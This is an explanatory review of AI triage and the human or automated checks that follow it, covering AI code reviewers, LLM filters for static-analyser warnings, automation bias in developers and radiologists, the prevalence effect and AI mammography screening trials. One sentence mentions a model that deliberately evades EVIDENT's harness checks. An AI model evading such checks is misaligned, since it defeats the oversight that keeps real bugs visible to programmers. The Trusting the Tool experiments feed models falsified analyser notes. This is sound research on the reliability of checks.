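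A better test would sequence patients whatever their face score. *Predicting Exome Sequencing Outcomes from Phenotypic Data in an African Patient Cohort* takes this approach, comparing D-Scores with exome results in 94 people with developmental disorders. This comparison can identify patients with a low score and a genetic diagnosis, whom a referral rule would miss. But it includes only people already chosen for sequencing. To count the children paediatricians never refer, researchers would have to photograph and sequence a random sample of children in ordinary paediatric practices.

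## Tests on known bugs: AI code reviewers and filters for security warnings

When a bug escapes code review, someone often finds and fixes it later, and the project's history helps show which change introduced it. Researchers can give an AI tool that old change and see whether it finds the bug. Missed referrals for genetic testing are harder to study, because a child who is never referred may never get a diagnosis, which leaves no record of the miss.

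AI tools do two triage jobs in software. An AI reviewer reads a proposed change and points programmers to code that looks wrong. If it misses a bug, a programmer who reads the rest of the change can still find it. An AI filter sorts the warnings from a static analyser, a tool that checks code for possible bugs without running it. Most of these warnings are false alarms, so the filter dismisses the ones it classes as harmless. If it dismisses a real bug, programmers never see the warning.

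### Tracing bugs to the changes that introduced them

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 old pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a known bug. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the project merged the change into its shared code. The other half escaped review and were reported and fixed later.

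For each escaped bug, Yang and colleagues had to work out which pull request had caused it. They used a method called SZZ:

1. Take the pull request that fixed the bug and list the lines it changed or deleted.
2. Look up in the project's history which earlier change last touched each of those lines.
3. Blame the pull request responsible for the largest share of them.

SZZ can pick the wrong change as the source of a bug. As *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) explains, it may pick a later change that only tidied the faulty lines. It also cannot trace a fix that only adds lines, such as a missing safety check. Yang and colleagues used a language model to screen out wrong matches, which cut 1,168 pairs of pull requests to 736, and then dropped poorly described bugs. They checked 40 of the remaining bugs, of both kinds, by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable.

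Each AI agent received the project as it stood before the change, along with the change and its description. Yang and colleagues restricted the agent's internet access, removed the project's later history and did not tell the agent that there was a bug. The agent listed its comments with the most serious first. Three language models then voted on whether any comment described the known bug.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that were discovered later. A review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

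For a team that already reviews its code, the 64.2% is the more useful figure because it is the share of bugs missed by people that the agent could catch. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, the half that people caught plus 64.2% of the other half. If the agent's misses were unrelated to people's, the total would be about 86%, so the agent is somewhat more likely to miss bugs that people also miss. The calculation assumes that people would review just as well with the agent's comments in front of them, although such comments can change where a reviewer looks.

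If programmers read only the lines that the agent commented on, they could find at most 71.9% of the bugs. That is more than the half that people caught alone, but they would miss about a fifth of the bugs that people catch now. All these percentages leave out bugs that nobody has found yet, which are probably harder to detect. CRBugBench also doesn't count false alarms, and Opus 5 made about six comments per pull request.

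Yang and colleagues also tested agents on 800 pull requests from two large private code collections at one company, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference explains about a fifth of the drop. To find the other bugs, a reviewer needs to know the project, read other files or run the code. The models may also have done better on the open-source projects because they had seen some of them, and their later fixes, during training. The private code was not in their training data.

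Across the six strongest models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but described the bug in only 56.2%. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. A human reviewer reads the same description and could easily make the same mistake.

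### Why another benchmark reports only a third

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. The best systems detected about 33% of known bugs in 174 pull requests from 11 Python projects. The strongest model tested was GPT-5.2. Apart from one commercial product, the systems received only the changed lines and a short description, and could not open other files or run code. All the bugs came from problems users reported after the change was in place, so the test had none of the easier bugs that human reviewers catch. Each pull request had only one labelled bug, and finding a different one did not count towards the 33%.

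GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 when it could revise its own review, and 33.8% of the escaped bugs in CRBugBench within its first ten comments. The similarity may be partly luck, because the model could explore the whole project in CRBugBench. But it suggests that the gap between 33% and 71.9% comes mostly from newer models and from including bugs that people had already caught.

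The commercial product, Google's Gemini Code Assist, detected only 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. The second figure is based only on the comments a tool makes, so a tool that made a single useful comment in a hundred reviews would score 100%. A team that judges its AI reviewer by the quality of its comments therefore learns almost nothing about the bugs the reviewer misses.

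### One execution confirms a bug, but dismissing it covers them all

Static analysers produce far more false alarms than most programmers will tolerate. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied warnings from the Chinese technology company Tencent, where programmers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each one. Of the 433 warnings studied, 328 were false alarms. They estimate that the share would be more than 90% if it included the warnings they had to leave out. A filter that dismissed only false alarms would save programmers a lot of time.

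Dismissing a warning is logically harder than confirming it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that a single execution that triggers a bug is enough to confirm it. Dismissing the warning means claiming that no possible execution triggers the bug. Anyone can check a confirmation by running the program with the offending input, but checking a dismissal this way would require trying every input. A single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, so trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

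Li and colleagues give an example from an Android audio driver. The driver copies numbers from another program into an array with 16 places, numbered 0 to 15. Before copying, it rejects any count above 16. The check makes the copying look safe, and both an earlier AI filter and human reviewers overlooked the bug:

1. An attacker supplies a count of −(2^32 − 17), or −4,294,967,279. The driver stores it as a 64-bit number, which has room for such values.
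2. The driver checks whether the count is greater than 16. A negative number is not, so it passes.
3. The driver copies the count into a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the last 32 bits. For this number, that has the same effect as adding 2^32, so the count becomes 17.
4. The driver writes to places 1 to 16. The array has no place 16, so the last number overwrites other memory.

The check would have worked if the driver had stored the count as a 32-bit number from the start. Someone who reads only the check and the copying loop cannot see the problem, because another file defines the count's type.

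### Letting an analyser decide

Li and colleagues built EVIDENT, a system that uses a language model but leaves the decision to dismiss a warning to Frama-C/Eva, a more precise static analyser. Eva tracks all the values each variable could have. It is sound, meaning that if it rules out an error in the program it analyses, that error cannot occur there.

Analysing a whole operating system this precisely is impractical. The language model therefore writes a harness, a short program that sets up what the driver needs and then calls the suspect code. Eva analyses the harness together with that code. There are three possible outcomes:

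- "Not a bug" means that the harness passed a set of checks and Eva ruled the error out. EVIDENT dismisses the warning.
- "Still a bug" means that Eva finished but could not rule the error out. The bug may or may not be real, and programmers still see the warning.
- "Unresolved" means that the model could not write an acceptable harness or that Eva produced no usable result. Programmers still see the warning.

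The filter keeps unresolved warnings because a failed analysis is not evidence that the code is safe. This rule also limits the harm a weak model can do. GPT-5.4 mini left 47 of 200 warnings unresolved, including three real bugs, while GPT-5.5 left only one. The weaker model therefore saved programmers less work but did not hide any of the bugs.

The 200 warnings came from Android drivers. Forty were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with two systems in which the language model makes the final decision: BugLens, an earlier filter, and Codex, a general coding agent. All the results in this table are for GPT-5.5:

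| Filter | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |

When GPT-5.5 made the decision, it dismissed between 27.5% and 45% of the real bugs. Codex dismissed fewer when told to be careful, but it still dismissed 11 real bugs. EVIDENT dismissed no real bugs with any of four language models, and it removed between 48.8% and 63.8% of the false alarms. BugLens dismissed between four and 17 real bugs, depending on the model.

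EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy in the table because accuracy counts every warning equally, and there are four false alarms for each real bug. BugLens would save programmers 39 more inspections than EVIDENT but miss 14 more bugs. That is a good trade only if saving about three inspections matters more than catching one bug, which is hard to believe for a security hole in a phone.

Li and colleagues also changed parts of EVIDENT to see which mattered. When GPT-5.5 chose the input values in the harness and nothing checked its work, the system lost nine bugs. When the inputs covered all possible values but the other checks were still missing, it lost one. In another version, GPT-5.5 made the final decision after seeing Eva's results. That version lost four bugs, more than Eva alone lost, and removed 98 false alarms, four fewer than Eva alone removed. In three of the four lost bugs, GPT-5.5 reasoned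 wrongly about how the C programming language handles whole numbers, which also matters in the audio driver.

### What the harness checks do not prove

Eva's proof applies to the harness, which may differ from the real driver. In the audio example, a language model might assume that the count is always between 0 and 16 and write that into the harness. Eva would correctly prove that the error cannot occur in the harness, and EVIDENT would then dismiss a real bug.

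To prevent this, EVIDENT requires the numerical inputs in a harness to cover every value that their type allows. It then checks three things:

- The harness has not narrowed those inputs before the driver's own code starts.
- Eva has reached the operation that the warning is about.
- The harness has not bypassed a step in the path that the warning describes and then rejoined the path later.

These checks catch mistakes that Li and colleagues had seen language models make, but they do not prove that every execution that triggers the bug in the driver can also happen in the harness. A harness might let each of two inputs take any value but exclude the one dangerous combination. It might also pass the path check even though no single execution goes through all the steps in order. A full proof would require analyzing the original program precisely, which the harness is meant to avoid. Li and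 colleagues also assume that the model is trying to do the task and do not consider one that deliberately evades the checks.

The evidence that the checks are good enough is that none of the 40 bugs was lost, but with a sample that small, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 7%. The runs with other models don't reduce this uncertainty much, because they used the same bugs. All but one of the 40 came from the same detector. Li and colleagues also developed the checks on these 200 warnings, although they used harnesses from a different language model and finalized the checks before the main test. Harnesses for other kinds of software may contain mistakes that the checks don't cover.

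### Real bugs that other filters dismissed

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested coding agents as filters on three sets of warnings. The OWASP Benchmark has 2,740 small Java programs, about half with a planted vulnerability. The Vul4J and OSS-Fuzz tests each used 50 warnings about real software. The table gives the results that look best when judged only by false alarms, plus two from Tencent.

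| Test | Filter | False alarms removed | Real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Benchmark | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | about 94% | 314 of 1,411 (22%) |
| Vul4J | OpenHands with GPT-5 | 28 of 30 (93%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| OSS-Fuzz | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 22 (95%) | 1 of 28 (4%) |
| Tencent | LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | 98% | about 26 of 105 (25%) |
| Tencent | LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 94% | about 13 of 105 (12%) |

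The filters removed nearly the same share of false alarms in all five cases, but the share of real bugs they dismissed ranged from 4% to 67%. Xiong and Zhang report the Vul4J and OSS-Fuzz results as percentages of all warnings, and the counts in the table are calculated from those percentages.

In the OWASP Benchmark, the agent dismissed an average of 22% of the real vulnerabilities, but the rate varied widely by type. It dismissed only 1.1% of the SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a database query. But it dismissed 84.5% of the cases of weak hashing and 77.2% of those of weak cryptography, in which a program protects data with an outdated method. Together with trust boundary violations and insecure cookies, these two types account for about 289 of the 314 lost vulnerabilities. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent may treat such warnings as advice on good practice,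 or assume protections that do not exist. Some teams might agree with a few of these dismissals. But a team that knew only the 22% average would not expect the filter to miss most cases of weak hashing.

On Vul4J, OpenHands with GPT-5 removed nearly all the false alarms but also two-thirds of the real vulnerabilities. With a DeepSeek model, it dismissed no real vulnerabilities but removed only 12 of 31 false alarms. The sample is small, and one author decided most of the labels alone.

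The OSS-Fuzz result is much better. The bugs in these projects were fixed after the model's training data ended, so it could not have remembered the fixes. Still, with one of 28 real vulnerabilities lost, the true loss rate could be as high as 18%. The result also depended on the set-up. When Claude Sonnet 4 received a different prompt and the complete source file but could not explore the project, it dismissed nine of the 28. When Xiong and Zhang let the agent run but stopped it from opening other files, it answered "unknown" in 26 cases that it had otherwise got right, and dismissed no real vulnerabilities. As with EVIDENT, a filter that is allowed to leave a case undecided does less harm when it lacks information.

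The Tencent filter, LLM4PFA, combines a language model with static analysis of which paths through the code are possible. Du and colleagues describe its recall as high but acknowledge it is below the 90% that companies expect. They tested it on only three common types of bug.

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may dismiss fewer real bugs. But the newer GPT-5.5 still dismissed more than a quarter of them in the Android test, so a better model does not remove the problem. These tests also show little about why a filter fails. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that they measure the end result and do not separate how a model treats correct evidence from how it treats incorrect evidence.

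### How a good score can hide lost bugs

The share of false alarms removed doesn't measure how many real bugs a filter keeps, because a filter that dismisses every warning scores 100%. In the Tencent study, LineVul, an older machine-learning model, dismissed all 433 warnings. Its accuracy was 76% because 76% of the warnings were false. None of the language models matched that accuracy without help from static analysis.

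Low elusion (few real bugs among the dismissed warnings) is also a poor guide to how many real bugs a filter misses. With GPT-4o, only 7% of the warnings that LLM4PFA dismissed were real bugs, but they made up a quarter of all the real bugs.

"Recall" can be misread here. Xiong and Zhang count false alarms as positives in their Vul4J and OSS-Fuzz tests, so the 93.3% recall of OpenHands with GPT-5 means that it identified 93.3% of the false alarms. A security team might think the filter kept 93.3% of the vulnerabilities, but it kept only a third of them.

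The count of real bugs depends on the judgment of Tencent's own reviewers, who labelled the warnings. If they wrongly dismissed a bug, a filter that made the same mistake got credit for removing a false alarm. Du and colleagues consider such mistakes very unlikely, because a second reviewer at Tencent re-examines the warnings that the first one dismissed. But reviewers did overlook the bug in the Android audio driver.

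The second review checks rejected cases, a step most pipelines lack. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model could replace at least one of the two rounds. If the model does only the first, a person reviewing its dismissals can recover some of the lost bugs, but if it replaces both, the 12% to 25% that LLM4PFA dismissed would be lost permanently.

Improving the analyser's own rules can also reduce false alarms. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) examined 500 false alarms from the static analyser CodeQL and rewrote its rules to exclude the patterns they found. The new rules removed 81.8% of those 500 false alarms but only 15.8% of all results from the original rules, because many of the patterns were specific to one project. They also removed one of the eight known real vulnerabilities, so a written rule can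 hide a bug just as a language model can. But programmers can read the rule, run it on old code to see what else it removes, and correct it before the next scan.

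## Experiments on the confirmatory check itself

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and an AI agent would together catch 82.1% of bugs, but this assumes that people search just as well when they can see the agent's comments. An experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on that assumption.

### Developers who start from an AI review

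Tufano and colleagues planted 48 issues in 12 small programs. Some were logic bugs, and others were problems such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the program. Then 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, wrote 72 reviews, 24 under each of three conditions:

- In the manual condition, they started with no comments.
- In the AI condition, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which ran GPT-4. They could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own.
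- In the complete condition, they started from a review that pointed out every planted issue. Tufano and colleagues had written it themselves but presented it as automatically generated, to find out how people would treat a near-perfect tool.

| | Manual | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| All issues reported, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
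| Distinct lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence from 1 to 5, mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers kept 89% of everything GPT-4 reported. If the developers had then searched for the rest as effectively as the manual reviewers did, they would have found about 71% of the planted issues, assuming people and GPT-4 miss issues independently. They found only 50%, so they added very few to those GPT-4 had already found.

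One explanation is anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards the first one they see. Individual developers commented on about the same number of lines in each condition. But the manual reviewers chose different lines from one another, while those who started from GPT-4's review mostly stayed near its comments. In a team that relies on two human reviewers, each can catch some of what the other misses if they start with no comments, but this probably happens less if both start from the same AI review.

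The extra issues in the AI condition were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3 and gave the planted issues an average of 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the additional issues from GPT-4. GPT-4 missed some serious bugs, including a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which are base 16.

The AI review didn't save time either. Differences in time were not statistically significant, and even developers with the complete review had to read each comment and check it against the code.

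With 24 reviews per condition, the experiment is too small to rule out a sizeable effect. In the statistical model, GPT-4's review left the odds of finding a planted issue almost unchanged, but the 95% interval runs from about half to about double. A reviewer who finds half the issues alone might therefore find anywhere from a third to two-thirds of them with GPT-4's review.

GPT-4 is now an old model. A better one would probably raise the number of bugs found, since developers who got the complete review kept nearly all of it. But it wouldn't necessarily make people search the uncommented lines more carefully, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the experiment with newer tools yet.

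The closest large study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), is observational. It covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects, before and after the projects adopted AI reviewers. When an AI agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents did the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases, and a human then replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project accepted the change. In two of the three groups of projects, these reviews reached a decision faster than reviews by humans alone.

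Zhong and colleagues did not count missed bugs, so a short reply could come from someone who read the code carefully and agreed. They found more warning signs of a poor review process when AI took part, but the increase came mainly from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that comments on every change will always trigger this sign.

Developers in real projects also seem less accepting of AI comments than the 89% suggests. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Adopting a suggestion means changing the code, which takes more conviction than leaving a comment in a review. Developers who ignore poor suggestions avoid acting on false alarms, but they may still skip lines the agent didn't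 comment on.

### Radiologists with wrong AI labels

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. Radiology is a good place to measure it because researchers can use scans of patients whose true condition they know.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists whether each of 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT scan. Half the X-rays came from patients with lung cancer. The radiologists read the same X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and had no help the first time. In the other sessions, each X-ray had a label, "normal" or "abnormal", chosen by one of the researchers, who deliberately made 12 of the labels wrong. The radiologists believed the labels came from an AI program. The analysis leaves out one radiologist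 who had doubted this.

The table gives the radiologists' errors on those 12 X-rays:

| Condition | Cancers missed when the label was wrongly "normal" | False alarms when the label was wrongly "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label stays in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label stays, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

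A wrong "normal" label made the radiologists about eight to twelve times as likely to miss the cancer. These multiples are imprecise because only four X-rays had such a label and only five radiologists read them. Correct labels made the radiologists more accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that they would do better without AI.

It does show that a human who reads every case is not necessarily an independent check. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the triage model misses ten of the 100 true ones. Suppose the model only labels the cases, and a radiologist who finds 95% of true cases unaided reads them all. Without the labels, the radiologist would find 9.5 of those ten on average. If the wrong "normal" labels lead the radiologist to miss a third of the ten, the number falls to about 6.7. The correct labels would have to raise the radiologist's sensitivity on the other 90 from 95%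 to about 98% to make up the loss. A radiologist who always accepted "normal" would find none of the ten, so labelling them would have the same effect as removing them before the radiologist's review.

Bernstein and colleagues cite an older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, in which one group read mammograms with detection software and another without it. When the software failed to mark a cancer, 21% of the readers who used it said cancer was present, compared with 46% of those without it.

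Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Doctors would not tolerate such a high error rate in a real product, but a lower one might make people trust the system more.

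Experts did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. When the AI wrongly flagged a scan, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. These results cover only false flags, and resisting a false flag may be easier than finding an aneurysm the AI missed, because the reader already knows which spot to judge.

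### Rare targets are easier to miss

Triage can affect the confirmatory check even if the reviewer never sees the model's output. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the original laboratory experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

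The effect extends beyond laboratory volunteers to people who read mammograms. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compared readings of the same mammograms in two settings, one where 1% of cases had cancer and one where 50% did. Readers missed some cancers in the first setting that they found in the second.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe the leading explanation for the effect, which involves two thresholds, one for how much evidence people need before they call something a target and one for how long they search before they give up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and may stop sooner. They can still tell targets from other objects about as well, but they say "nothing there" more readily, so misses rise and false alarms usually fall.

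In the 10,000-case example, triage raises prevalence from 1% to 4.3% among the cases it passes and lowers it to 0.13% among those it rejects. The prevalence effect should therefore make reviewers more likely to recognise a true case among those that pass, which may partly offset any automation bias, but also more likely to miss one among the rejects.

This could distort audits of the rejected cases. Suppose the auditors find 95% of true cases among the passed cases but only 70% among the rejects, because true cases are rare there. The team would then estimate the triage model's sensitivity at about 92% when it is actually 90%. The error would be larger for a model that missed more.

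A team can reduce this problem by mixing the sampled rejects into the ordinary queue without marking them. If it samples a tenth of the rejects, the queue grows from 2,070 cases to 2,863, of which 3.2% are true. Reviewers then apply the same standard to every case because they cannot tell which ones the model rejected.

Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. This feedback probably teaches people how rare the targets are, so the effect may be weaker for reviewers who seldom learn what happened to a case.

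These experiments controlled prevalence directly. The effect of prevalence in a real pipeline is less certain, because a triage model also leaves reviewers with fewer cases and a different mix of easy and hard ones, and reviewers often see the model's scores.

### When another model does the checking

A language model that checks a tool's output can defer to the tool much as people do. *Trusting the Tool* asked language models whether C or C++ functions were vulnerable. Some functions contained a real vulnerability, and others were the repaired versions. The models also received notes from a static analyser about checks in the code, such as whether the program tests an index before using it.

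The researchers falsified some of these notes, claiming either that a missing check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing or did not work (a false alarm). The models could have refuted either kind by reading the function.

DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Contrary to expectation, false alarms raised the share of repaired functions that it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. The researchers then tested seven more models, and false assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the study's 11 model configurations.

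The models' answers suggest why. After a false alarm, a model typically looked for the check, found it and rejected the note. After a false assurance, it more often repeated the note as fact. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each statement separately, however, it refuted about three-quarters of both kinds, so it could usually tell that an assurance was false but often didn't check.

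The size of the effect varied. On a new set of functions, false assurances lowered the share of vulnerabilities that deepseek-chat found by only six points, which was not statistically significant. In the researchers' pooled data, the drop was eight points. Models that call nearly every function vulnerable are harder to mislead with assurances, but they are also of little use as a check.

By contrast, wrong labels misled the radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study in both directions, perhaps because the task was different. A model can settle whether a line of code contains a check by reading it, but a radiologist may still be unsure after looking again at a faint shadow.

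For a staged pipeline, deferring to false assurances is the worse kind of error, because the confirming model then accepts the triage stage's misses.

Two models can also miss the same bug even when neither sees the other's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that choosing a checker from another developer would help, but some bugs leave no sign in the code for any model to find.

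*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested Claude as a reviewer of code written by a Claude model, using five Python functions with one planted bug each. One function estimated interest rates or similar values between known points but used the wrong interpolation method. In all five reviews of this function, Claude questioned whether the data were sorted and declared the implementation correct. The code implemented the wrong method correctly, and nothing in it stated which method the users needed. In a further test of four models from three families, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. Five functions are too few to estimate how common such bugs are.

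### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A common suggestion is that people judge for themselves before they see the AI's judgement. Tufano and colleagues recommend this for code review but did not test it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images before seeing AI feedback. After the feedback, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those changes stayed the same at other error rates, the feedback would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold is about 42%.

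Some people therefore still give up a correct answer after committing to it. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it cannot show how much the order helped. Recording the first judgement also lets a team count how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one, and take a second look at any case that either the person or the AI flagged.

Developers may not like working this way. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, had ten people at a Swedish company try two versions of an AI assistant. One gave its review at the start, and the other only answered questions. Participants generally preferred the version that gave its review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, where a reviewer who doesn't understand the code well has the most reason to rely on the AI. The researchers did not measure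 how many bugs people found with each version.

Hiding all of the AI's output prevents it from influencing the reviewer. In the experiments above, radiologists missed 2.7% of cancers when they saw no AI label, but 21% to 33% of the same cancers when the AI wrongly labeled them "normal". But hiding the output also removes the benefit of correct labels. And if reviewers receive only the cases that the model passed, they know that the model considered each one suspicious, even without seeing a score. Mixing in randomly chosen cases that the model rejected helps here too.

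Smaller changes to how people see the output have weaker support. When Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that the hospital would not keep the AI label, false alarms fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, but the fall in misses was not statistically significant. Drawing a box around suspicious areas reduced misses from 33.0% to 20.7%. This is surprising because an X-ray with a wrong "normal" label had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays left the radiologists with more attention to spare. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

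Warnings and instructions have done little so far:

- *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* found no significant difference between groups of radiologists whom researchers had primed with different attitudes to AI.
- Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners. They looked for up to 60% longer at complex code with a label saying that AI had written it, but they did not scan it more thoroughly. The study didn't measure how many bugs they found.
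- In *Trusting the Tool*, rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions. On new functions the gain was about eight points and not statistically significant.

Planted test cases address the prevalence effect. Airports already project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tell the screener the image was planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find rare letters among similar shapes and added extra trials that always contained a target. In an eye-tracking experiment, the students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets with the extra trials and 68.0% without them. False alarms did not increase significantly.

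The improvement depended on which targets the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os. The eye-tracking data suggest this was because they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, without inspecting more of the shapes. A hospital that planted only typical tumours might therefore get no better at finding unusual ones, which a triage model is also likely to miss. It would do better to plant examples of the model's own misses, taken from random samples of rejected cases, but it could not include kinds of miss that nobody has found yet.

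*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted cases are still useful for measuring how many true cases a reviewer finds.

The best-supported remedy for AI checkers in *Trusting the Tool* was to verify the notes before making the final judgement. The model first checked each note against the code in a separate call, then judged the function with a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances and did no harm when the notes were true. A second model gained six points, which was not statistically significant. Having the model judge the function before it saw any notes helped it use true notes but gave little protection against false assurances.

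The same model still does both steps, so a bug that it cannot recognise will get past both. A different kind of check can avoid this. EVIDENT lost no real bugs when a static analyser decided which Android warnings to dismiss, but lost some when GPT-5.5 made the final decision. For the function with the wrong interpolation method, the model had no information about what the users wanted. A test could reveal that bug if its expected answer came from the written requirements and not from the code.

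## Clinical trials of AI triage in mammography screening

When a screening programme misses a breast cancer, the tumour often grows until the woman or her doctor notices it. Researchers can therefore test a triage model on real patients and count many of its misses within a few years. They can rarely count missed referrals or lost emails this way.

### Double reading and interval cancers

Double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, is standard in European screening programmes. In Germany, if either radiologist sees something suspicious, they discuss the exam with a senior colleague. If the suspicion remains, they call the woman back for further tests, which radiologists call a recall. This section uses "recall" only in that sense, not to mean sensitivity.

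Double reading takes a lot of work for each cancer it finds. In the Swedish trial described below, radiologists working without AI did 109,692 readings and found 262 cancers, or about 420 readings per cancer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines interval cancers as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The number of interval cancers is a delayed and imperfect count of misses, because some of the tumours were invisible or did not exist at the time of the mammogram. Radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20% to 30% of interval cancers, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).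 The count can also leave out misses, since a slow-growing tumour that radiologists overlook may stay hidden until the next screening, where its detection counts as a success.

### Three uses of a low-risk score

Researchers in three countries gave AI different amounts of authority over exams that it scored as low risk:

- In Sweden's MASAI trial, one radiologist read these exams instead of two. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the set-up and the cancers found at screening.
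- In Spain's AITIC trial, these exams counted as normal without anyone reading them. The results are in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026).
- In Germany's PRAIM study, the AI tagged these exams as "normal", but two radiologists still read them. It also alerted radiologists who had cleared an exam that it considered highly suspicious. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report the results.

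| | MASAI | AITIC | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Randomly chosen women who had standard double reading | Standard double reading of the same exams | Exams that radiologists chose to read without AI |
| Women analysed | 105,915 | 31,301 | 461,818 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 7.3 and 6.3 | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) |
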